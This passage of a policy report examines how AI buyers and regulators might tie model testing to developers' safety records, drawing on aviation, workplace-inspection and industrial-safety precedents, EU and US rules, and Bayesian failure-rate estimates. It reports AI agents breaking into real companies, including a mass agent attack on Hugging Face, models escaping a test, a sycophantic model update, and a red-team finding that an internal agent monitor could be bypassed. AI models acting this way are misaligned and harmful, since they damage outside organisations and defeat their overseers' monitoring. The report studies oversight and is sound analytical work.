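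The FAA also approved the MAX partly on the record of an older design. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the agency had first certified in 1967, so the agency examined mainly the changes and the areas they affected. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thinks treating the MAX as a new aircraft might have exposed the danger. Experts told a special committee set up by the transportation secretary that it would have made no difference, but that committee still wanted reviewers to look harder at how several changes combine. AI buyers face the same problem when a developer presents a new model as an update, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

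Department of Transportation OIG (2020) reported that Boeing, the FAA and the OIG itself identified problems while the MAX was being certified, though not specifically with that aircraft. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers and inspectors objected to a plan to move staff from early checks to audits after certification. They called the idea "fundamentally flawed", partly because a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own designs correctly.

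After the crashes, Congress tightened the rules on delegating design work. The FAA also took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, the last check on each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It partly restored this authority from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, inspectors found comparable production quality whether Boeing or the FAA had issued the certificates. The FAA therefore restored the authority in full from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

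Having the FAA and Boeing alternate weeks was a sensible way to find out whether Boeing could do the job. The FAA had its own results from the same production lines, so it did not have to rely on the company's word. But Boeing knew whose week it was, and good production results are weak evidence that its staff would speak up about a dangerous design. An AI buyer could similarly repeat some of a developer's tests, and repeat fewer if the results keep agreeing.

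The main difference from AI is that the FAA started with the power to approve aircraft, lent some of it to Boeing and could take it back. AI developers mostly approve their own models already, so a buyer has nothing to withdraw after a failure unless the contract already provides for it.

### Workplace inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees about 8 million US workplaces and, together with state agencies, can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). One of its programmes, which sent inspectors to workplaces that had reported high injury rates, is the nearest thing to a large, measured trial of using past harm to direct scrutiny.

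It is normally hard to tell whether such inspections work. If inspectors visit a factory after an unusually bad year, injuries will probably fall the next year even if the visit achieved nothing, because part of the bad year was bad luck. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing dangerous workplaces that OSHA had chosen at random for inspection with those it had not chosen.

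They found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. The average workplace in the comparison would therefore have had about 27 serious injuries without an inspection, and would still have had about 24 with one.

The researchers then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. It could have prevented up to twice as many by sending inspectors where they would prevent the most injuries. Those workplaces are hard to identify, because a dangerous workplace may be dangerous for reasons that an inspector cannot change. But choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, recommends that OSHA adopt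 such methods.

Past injuries were therefore a reasonable starting point, but OSHA could have done much better by combining them with other information in a forecast. These gains are estimates, since OSHA did not try the other rules. OSHA also made its random selection only from workplaces it already considered dangerous, and Johnson and colleagues use part of their appendix to examine whether the results apply to other workplaces.

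The better rules also account for a firm's size. A large warehouse with an ordinary injury rate can have more injuries than a small workshop with a high one. An AI buyer deciding where to send testers likewise has to consider how much its staff will use each model. If one model fails half as often per use as another but is used ten times as much, it will produce five times as many failures.

AI buyers cannot copy the forecasting method directly. Machine learning can find patterns among thousands of workplaces, but only a dozen or so developers make the most capable models. A factory usually keeps much the same machines from year to year, while a developer may replace its model twice in a year. An inspector who finds a saw without a guard can require the employer to fit one. Extra testing of an AI model prevents harm only if the developer fixes the fault or the buyer restricts how staff use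 the model, and the Pentagon's warnings about Grok show that this does not happen automatically.

The random choice is easier to copy. A large agency that buys dozens of AI products could pick a few at random each year for deeper testing, regardless of their developers' records. After several years it would know whether the extra testing had led to fewer failures in use, which nobody knows now.

### The "proven in use" argument

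IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a controller that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Engineers normally have to show they followed a demanding development process. For an existing component, they can instead argue that it is "proven in use", meaning that its operating history shows that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely.

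This is a much narrower argument than trusting a manufacturer with a good name. It applies to a particular version of a component with a limited, clearly specified function. The component must have run for long enough, its new conditions of use must be the same or nearly the same as the old ones, and users must have reported failures reliably. A new AI model falls short on most of these requirements.

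A new model is a different product from its predecessor, even if their names are similar. Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest that even repeating the same training recipe would produce a different product. A hosted service can also change while customers are using it. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

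A good record may not carry over to new conditions of use. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, reused unchanged guidance code that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket picked up sideways speed faster than the old one. A number grew too large for the space the code had reserved for it, the guidance system shut down, and the rocket was lost less than a minute after launch.

AI models constantly meet new conditions because customers connect them to new tools and give them new kinds of work. Unlike the pressure changes that a chemical plant's controller handles, some of these conditions are deliberately chosen to make the model fail. People who want help with a crime will keep rewording a request until something works, so a million ordinary conversations without a failure are weak evidence about what those people will find.

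A safety record depends on reliable fault reporting. A plant's operators will usually find out if a shutdown controller fails, but many AI failures are much less obvious. A user may never notice that a summary left out the most important paragraph, and someone who gets usable instructions for an attack has good reason not to report it. The companies that Anthropic contacted after its models broke into their systems had not noticed the break-ins.

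Accumulating enough operating hours is the only condition that AI could meet easily. If a system runs for a given number of hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below three divided by that number. To show that a controller fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours, they would need about 30 million hours without such a failure, which could take 1,000 controllers more than three years. At its 2025 rate of use, ChatGPT would handle 30 million messages in about 17 minutes.

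But the calculation depends on how reliably users report failures. If they report one dangerous failure in ten, the same confidence requires ten times as many messages. If they never report a certain kind of failure, no number of messages is enough. The new model also has no record of use yet, because all of these messages were exchanged with the old one.

Even a developer with a perfect record therefore cannot call a new model proven in use. The argument could still work for smaller decisions. For example, an agency might have used one fixed version of a model to sort letters for a year and checked a sample of its work. If the agency wants to give the same system to another office that sorts the same kind of letters, that experience is directly relevant, and repeating every test would waste time. A developer might also make the argument for an input filter that it reuses unchanged on a new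 model, although users may send a more capable model different requests.

### Firms learn what is counted

OSHA chose sites to inspect using injury rates reported by employers, so an employer could try to avoid inspection by making the workplace safer or by recording fewer of its injuries. According to a post from the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, choosing sites by injury rate alone sent inspectors to many firms that were following the rules. It also missed dangerous firms whose rates were low because their reports were inaccurate or because nobody had come to serious harm yet. The post describes a plan to look for other warning signs, such as financial trouble and breaches of unrelated regulations, which a firm cannot hide by leaving an injury off a form.

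AI developers would have similar opportunities. Without lying, a developer could search less thoroughly for incidents or train its models on the tests that buyers are known to use.

Some measures would discourage behaviour that a buyer wants. Rollbacks were on the FDA's list, and a high number might well indicate careless releases, but counting them against developers would penalise OpenAI for withdrawing the GPT-4o update within days. The next developer in that position might leave the model in use while trying to patch it. The time between the first warning and the withdrawal would be a better measure, though a developer could shorten it by being slow to recognise a warning.

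Reviewers can also end up focusing on whatever is easy to count. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of manufacturers' delegated work often turned up minor problems, such as paperwork errors, instead of threats to critical systems. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a culture that equated compliance with safety. An AI buyer could make the same mistake by checking that a developer has published a safety framework, filed its reports on time and run the usual tests, without finding out whether the model behaves safely.

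The best protection in these cases was information the firm did not control. Johnson and colleagues could measure the effect of inspections because some were assigned at random. The FAA could judge Boeing's certificates because its own inspectors issued certificates every other week. For AI, a buyer's own logs and private tests would provide similar protection.

Any reduction in scrutiny also needs a way to expire. The FAA kept relying on the 737's long history after Boeing had added software that the old aircraft never had. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A buyer could likewise write down what its trust in a developer's record depends on, such as the same kind of work, the same tools and the same team monitoring the alerts. If the next version starts operating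 software on its own, the buyer would then have to test it without relying on how well its predecessor behaved as a chatbot.

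## What do current rules let buyers and regulators do with a record?

No published rule in the EU or the US appears to base the amount of testing a model gets on how its developer's earlier models behaved. Several rules leave officials free to use a record. The EU's code of practice comes closest to tying testing to a record, because it lets a developer skip outside testing of a new model that closely resembles an older one with acceptable risks.

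### The EU's exemption for similar models

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter assumed these duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Developers can meet the duties by following the chapter, under which both the developer's own staff and independent external evaluators test a model, with two exceptions.

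One is for a "similarly safe or safer model". To use it, the developer first picks a "safe reference model", which will usually be one of its own. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the code came out on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU AI Office has the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and guardrails. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
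- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference and must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. There must also be no known difference in abilities, tendencies or guardrails that could materially increase the risk. The developer can ignore small gains in ability that don't materially raise the risk, but must leave a safety margin for uncertain measurements.

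The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. The code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer of a small coding model could therefore skip outside tests for biological weapons but still need them for cyberattacks.

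The benchmark condition excludes most new flagship models because they are more capable than the developer's previous best. The exemption is mainly useful for smaller, cheaper versions and light updates. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives it as one reason the code stays focused on the most advanced models.

A model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment. This gap matters less every month, because a new model would have to score no higher than one that is now well over a year old.

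The exemption also covers duties other than testing before release. Developers normally have to give outside evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest guardrails. They don't have to do this for a risk on which the model counts as similarly safe. They also don't need to publish a summary of their report on such a model, and if the model counts as similarly safe on every risk, they can skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office. Outsiders are therefore less likely to find out if the developer got the comparison wrong.

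The other exception applies when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Brundage and colleagues point out that the small number of qualified assessors could be a real constraint. A developer with a poor record could in principle use this exception for its most capable model.

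### How a model loses the exemption

A reference model loses its status when it no longer meets the conditions, most likely because new evidence gives reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. The developer then has six months to find another reference model for the newer model or to complete everything it skipped, including the outside evaluation.

Suppose a developer releases a large model in January after a full assessment, and a smaller version in March under the exemption for cyberattacks. In June the developer learns that the large model has broken into a real company. The developer can no longer use the large model to justify the small one's exemption, but it has until December to have the small one tested. The appendix on similar models does not require the developer to withdraw the small model in the meantime, although the rest of the code still requires the developer to restrict or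 withdraw a model if it decides the risks are unacceptable.

OpenAI was offering federal agencies GPT-6 Astra about two months after it released GPT-5.6. At that pace, a developer could easily replace the small model before the six-month deadline, and nobody outside the company would ever have tested it.

The six months apply only when the reference model loses its status. If the new evidence is about the small model itself, that model no longer meets the criteria, and the appendix sets no grace period.

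### The code compares models, not companies

The code's glossary defines "model" in these comparisons as a single version of a model. The criteria are the same for all developers, including Anthropic and xAI, whatever their safety records. A developer can use the exemption for a less capable model even if its record is terrible, but not for a more capable one even if its record is excellent.

It is unclear how the criteria for reference models apply to failures by the company rather than by a model. OpenAI's staff missed early alerts before the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, so there are fairly clear grounds to question its use as a reference model for cyberattacks. An older OpenAI model that took no part is harder to judge. OpenAI presumably monitored it in the same way, but none of the criteria mention the developer's monitoring. The AI Office could argue that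 weak monitoring is one of the "other reasonable grounds" for doubting a model, since the code is meant to be read in a way that serves its purpose of reducing systemic risk. OpenAI could reply that the criteria are about models rather than developers.

A developer's past matters more in other parts of the code. When the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose earlier assessments were too optimistic should therefore leave a larger margin. A near miss involving the model or a similar one can oblige the developer to redo the risk assessment and send the AI Office an updated report. Incidents and near misses can also be a reason to review the developer's whole safety framework. In all these cases, the developer is the first to judge whether its own past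 is relevant.

The regulator's opinion of a developer directly affects only the deadline for its report on a model. A developer normally has to give the AI Office this report by the time of release. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as an interim version comes first. The interim version has to justify the release, but it doesn't have to include the detailed case for treating the model as similarly safe. A trusted developer could therefore release a model without outside tests and explain why three weeks later. The extension rewards good conduct but doesn't change how much testing is required.

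### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

The European Commission's *Article 92*, the Act's provision on evaluations, lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the office does not have to accept a developer's comparison. It can do this if the developer's answers to its questions were not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can also ask for access to the source code.

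If those tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

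Neither article mentions a developer's history, but neither prevents the office from using it to choose whom to investigate, and a string of incidents is an obvious reason to suspect a systemic risk. Article 93 also lets the Commission make a developer's promises binding. If a company under investigation promised outside testing of its next few models as part of a plan to reduce the risk, the Commission could hold it to that. This would be much closer to a rule based on a record than anything in the code, though the Commission would have to accept that testing counts as reducing the risk.

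So far the AI Office has only asked questions. The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice", with its formal powers in reserve. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the requests covered security, monitoring after release and how developers allow independent testing. Soares adds that the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public code library.

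The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions: how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These questions cover a developer's whole record, including its response to incidents. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.

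Any investigation will face a legal problem, because the Act exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during tests. The Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing, because lawmakers built the Act around products that companies place on the market. OpenAI never planned to make a product of the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

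Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised the related problem that a developer can tell the regulator it has replaced the offending model. A regulator that can only judge models one at a time then has to start again, even if the people training the models and watching the alerts haven't changed. Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the code, which would at least let the regulator follow a company from one model to the next.

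Checking developers' claims requires staff, and the chairs who drafted the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. The exemption for similar models is a good example of their concern, since the developer chooses the reference model, runs the benchmarks and draws the conclusion.

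### How US officials judge a contractor

American purchasing law makes much more use of a company's history, but for a different purpose. Before awarding a contract, an official must decide whether the winning company is fit to receive it, the yes-or-no test under the Federal Acquisition Regulation described earlier. When several companies compete, officials may also compare their past performance.

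Section 1126 of title 41 of the US Code governs that comparison. It covers cost, schedule, compliance with specifications and "other relevant performance factors". Officials must let bidders submit information about their earlier work, including work for commercial customers, and must consider it. If no information exists on a bidder's past performance, officials must not rate the bidder favourably or unfavourably on that factor.

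A neutral rating is a fair way to stop established suppliers from shutting out newcomers, but it would be a poor guide to how much testing a model needs. An official who knows nothing about a developer's models has more to find out than one who has two years of logs on them. The statute doesn't prevent the official from giving the newcomer a neutral rating in the competition and then testing its model thoroughly.

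xAI's record could in principle have counted against it under these rules. An official might have treated Grok's posts of July 2025 as a relevant performance factor, or asked xAI's commercial customers how the model behaved. But the rules only help an official decide who gets the contract. They don't help an official who wants to buy Grok decide whether to test it for two weeks or six.

They may also lead officials to examine the wrong company. Agencies often buy software through resellers, which makes the reseller the contractor. Officials can't tell from a reseller's record of delivering licences on time whether the model will help someone plan an attack.

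### White House guidance and GSA's new clause

White House guidance bases AI testing requirements on how an agency will use a system. In April 2025, the budget office told agencies in memo M-25-21 to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, among other things. In a companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, the office told agencies to write contracts that let them monitor and evaluate a system while they use it. Under this approach, a model that helps decide benefit claims gets more testing than one that drafts newsletters, regardless of who developed them.

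Starting with where a model will be used is sensible, since the same failure does far more damage in one office than in another. But it doesn't help an agency choose between two developers' models for the same job, or decide which of them needs longer testing.

GSA's contract clause for AI, issued in autumn 2026, gives agencies stronger powers than they had when they bought Grok and GPT-5.6. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers can add it to existing ones. GSA's September agreement with OpenAI therefore doesn't automatically include the new terms.

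The clause, as Will describes it, lets the government run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The government can suspend use of the model at any time, whereas a June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor satisfactorily fixed any performance problems. The contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that makes the model more biased, weakens its guardrails or makes its answers less reliable.

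An agency could use these powers to test a developer with a bad record more often, and to stop using its model while the tests run. An official who received a warning like the GSA team's report on Grok could now act on it. But as Will describes the clause, the agency never has to act, and the assessments the clause provides for are automated. Automated assessments are easy enough to repeat every week, but they are a poor substitute for a skilled person spending several days trying to get past the guardrails.

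The seven-day notice is of limited use. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o three days after completing the rollout, so a notice sent on the seventh day would have described a model that staff were no longer using. OpenAI also hadn't realised that it was making the model worse, and a contractor can report only the changes it knows about.

The duty is also limited to changes to the model and doesn't cover events at the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any change to the product federal staff were using, so this part of the clause probably would not have required OpenAI to tell GSA.

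The main contractor must also use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, which comes close to requiring it to look at a developer's record. A reseller of Grok might reasonably take this to include reading about the July 2025 posts. The June draft more specifically called for "due diligence" over the model's developers and operators, among others, but GSA dropped that wording after two rounds of public comment.

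### Testing before release in the US

The rules described so far cover government purchases, while separate arrangements cover testing before a model goes on sale to anyone. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

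The White House had not published the finished framework when CBS News reported on it in September, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Nobody outside the arrangement can therefore tell whether a developer's record affects how long the government tests its models. It might, because a tester at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, who had read OpenAI's incident reports would have strong reason to look for similar behaviour in OpenAI's next model.

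The government can also use export controls to compel companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. After what happened to Anthropic, a company deciding whether to refuse government testing has reason to doubt the White House official's remark that it is voluntary.

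Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

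The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. Most of it would take effect after 18 months. None of these main provisions makes the amount of testing depend on a developer's history. But evaluators inside a company would probably learn its record better than any outsider, and could plan their tests accordingly. They would have been well placed to ask about the alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed on 27 June.

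| Rules | What triggers testing | Who tests | Does the developer's history count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Release of a model, unless an exception applies | The developer and outside evaluators | Partly, through incidents and earlier assessments; the exemption itself compares models |
| EU AI Office's powers | Inadequate answers or a suspected systemic risk | The office or experts it appoints | No rule, but it can prompt an investigation |
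| US contractor rules | Nothing | Nobody | Yes, in deciding who gets the contract |
| White House guidance of 2025 | High-impact use | The agency | No |
| GSA clause | The government's choice | The government | No rule |
| US voluntary framework | Planned release of an advanced model, if the developer agrees | The federal government, including CAISSI | Unknown, because the text is unpublished |
| Proposals in Congress | Varies by bill | A new regulator or evaluators it oversees | Not in the main provisions |

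### The danger of favouritism

A rule based on safety records would give officials another way to favor some companies over others. Testing takes time, and a developer that has to wait an extra month may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Every large developer has had failures, so an official with a grudge could always find one to justify more testing. This objection is serious, especially in the US, where the government buys from, regulates and promotes the same few companies.

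The action against Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell a security measure from retaliation. Export controls restrict which foreigners can receive sensitive technology, so on its face the action was about who could get the models, not about Anthropic's past conduct. But Anthropic had also refused the military terms that xAI accepted. That doesn't show that the Commerce Department was retaliating, and the department may have had good security reasons. Without published criteria, though, outsiders can't tell whether it would have treated another developer with an equally capable model the same way.

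CAISI is independent of the developers, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which took the action against Anthropic. Its staff could run honest tests while someone more senior decides which models they test, for how long, and what happens to the results. All three proposals in Congress would put the new regulator in the same department, so none would solve this problem.

GSA's clause raises similar worries. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most of that language from the final clause but kept its right to assess models for unsolicited ideological content. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wondered whether officials could use this right to refuse companies whose models produce content they dislike (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern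 to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thought the final version left "a little bit of room" for an official to pressure a supplier, but much less than the earlier drafts.

The EU could also be accused of treating developers unequally. The Commission sent detailed questions about incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the reports mention no similar questions to Google or Meta, whose models had also broken into real companies. The difference could have an innocent explanation, such as the number of incidents or where the victims were. The Commission would find it easier to defend its choice if it had announced beforehand which kinds of incident lead to which questions.

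The obvious remedy is to publish criteria. For example, a government could announce that any developer whose model attacked a real organisation in the past year will get an extra week of testing on how its agents behave. Under that rule, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would all have had the extra week in the autumn of 2026, and an official who wanted to spare one of them would have had to explain why. The criteria should refer to events that an outsider can check, because a term like "unreliable partner" could cover almost anything, including turning down a military contract.

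Developers should also have a right of reply. The official would show the company the evidence against it and allow a short, fixed period for corrections, perhaps two weeks, before making a final decision and publishing the reasons. This would improve the record and protect the company. Meta and Irregular, for instance, gave different accounts of who was responsible for the same break-in, and an official who had heard only one could easily have got it wrong. Testing should start while the company prepares its reply, so that developers can't use the procedure to delay testing.

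Current law already includes some protections for companies being evaluated. The US statute on past performance lets bidders submit their own information. When the Commission asks for access to a model under the AI Act, it must state the legal basis, the purpose and its reasons. Extending either protection to a decision about how long to test would not be hard.

Even with these safeguards, a government can write neutrally worded criteria that in practice apply to only one company, and it may keep its reasons secret on security grounds, as the NSA did with its review of Grok. Ignoring records would not solve this problem, because officials would still decide which models to test and for how long. They could favour a company just as easily by testing its model lightly without explaining why.

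## How much testing does a given record call for?

No current rule sets the amount of testing from a developer's record, so a buyer who wants to base it on the record has to calculate it. The buyer needs to know what different amounts of testing can find and what they cost, and has to estimate how likely the next model is to fail. Simple arithmetic is enough to decide which of several developers' models should get the most testing. It also shows that even an excellent record proves very little about the worst harms.

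### Four levels of audit

Under Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs), auditors get more time and access at each higher level, so they have to trust less of what the company tells them.

| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic guardrail failures; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
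| AAL-2 | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs; unredacted safety documents; past incidents; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything, including the inner workings of all models | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
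| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues attach very high uncertainty to these cost estimates, but the costs are small next to a large contract. A $1 million audit would add half a percent to the cost of one of the Pentagon's $200 million AI agreements.

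After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding goes out of date quickly and reveals little about the company. At AAL-2, auditors also repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get.

A buyer with little money might do better to ask for more access than for more weeks of testing. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the employee found agents that the system failed to monitor and a single setting that could route traffic around it. Three weeks is a typical length for AAL-1, but the employee had far deeper access to Anthropic's systems than AAL-1 provides.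 Testing the model from outside for another three months probably would not have revealed either problem.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year and, at the earliest, AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. For now, buyers mostly choose between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave open which developer needs which level. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that produced a system within three months of the best at some point in the past year. They say higher levels may suit situations where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. Neither recommendation depends on a developer's record, but that record is decent evidence of whether the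 company gives in to those incentives.

### Weighing a short record

Suppose one developer has had no serious failures in a year and another has had four in three years. Taken literally, the first record implies a failure rate of zero, but one year is too short to establish that. The second implies 1.33 failures a year, but some of the four failures may have been bad luck. With so little data, it makes sense to combine each developer's record with the industry's typical failure rate.

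Engineers have long used industry-average failure rates to estimate risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses them in its risk models of American nuclear power plants, and *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the Commission, explains how to estimate them. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar approach for AI, starting from the usual rate of harm in the field, which differs between medical imaging and share trading, and refining it as incidents accumulate.

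The standard method begins with a gamma distribution, a curve showing which failure rates the buyer finds plausible before looking at the developer's own record. The curve has two settings, a and b. In effect, the buyer starts as if it had already watched typical developers for a period b and counted a failures, so the industry average is a/b. If a developer then has n failures in an exposure of E, its expected failure rate is:

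(a + n) / (b + E)

This is a weighted average, as *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) explains. The developer's own rate, n/E, gets a weight of E/(E + b), which increases as the record gets longer, and the industry average gets the remaining weight.

In this invented example, the industry averages one serious failure for every two model-years, where a model-year is one model in use for one year. The buyer sets a = 1 and b = 2.

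| Developer | Failures | Model-years | Expected failures per model-year | If the record counts at half weight | If only half of failures come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clean developer | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Troubled developer | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.43 |

The clean developer's year gets a weight of one third, which lowers its expected rate from 0.50 to 0.33. The troubled developer's three years get a weight of three fifths, so its expected rate is twice the industry average but below the rate in its own record.

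The half-weight column is for a record that comes entirely from old models. The buyer halves both the failures and the exposure, which moves the estimates for both developers towards the industry average because there is less evidence about them. Incomplete reporting instead makes both developers look worse. If only half of all failures come to light, the clean developer's year without reported failures counts as only half a year of evidence, and the troubled developer probably had more than its four known failures. This assumes that the industry average already includes unreported failures.

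*The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference (2009)* shows why it helps to blend an expert's guess with observed losses. It simulates 15 years of company losses with a true average of 0.6 a year. The first four years happen to have no losses, so the raw average at that point is zero. An estimate that starts from an expert's guess of 0.5 would be about 0.3, which is too low but much closer to the true average.

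The hard part is choosing b, which determines how fast the buyer learns from a record. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) interprets b as the time without any failure that would make the buyer halve its estimate. A buyer who would do so after two model-years without a failure should set b to 2. The buyer can also choose b by estimating how much developers differ. *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) explains how to convert an average and a spread into a and b. The settings in the example correspond to an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a wide spread. A buyer who thinks developers are much alike should choose a larger b, so that individual records count for less.

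The public record of AI failures is too patchy to give a reliable industry average, so trying several values is sensible. If b is anywhere from 1 to 4 and the average stays at 0.5, the clean developer's expected rate is between 0.25 and 0.40, and the troubled developer's is higher throughout, between 0.86 and 1.13.

The method also assumes that failures happen independently and at a steady average rate. AI models' failures often don't, because a single flaw can produce thousands of bad answers in a week. A buyer should therefore count causes instead of episodes. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, counts as one failure even though about 700 agents joined it. Model-years are also a crude measure of exposure, and a buyer who can get task counts would do better to use them.

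### From a failure rate to a level of testing

To choose a level of testing, the buyer needs to estimate the probability that a developer's next model will have at least one serious failure in its first year. This is 33% for the newcomer, 25% for the developer with a clean record and 60% for the one with a troubled record. The formula is 1 − ((b + E)/(b + E + 1))^(a + n), which accounts for the buyer's uncertainty about the true failure rate.

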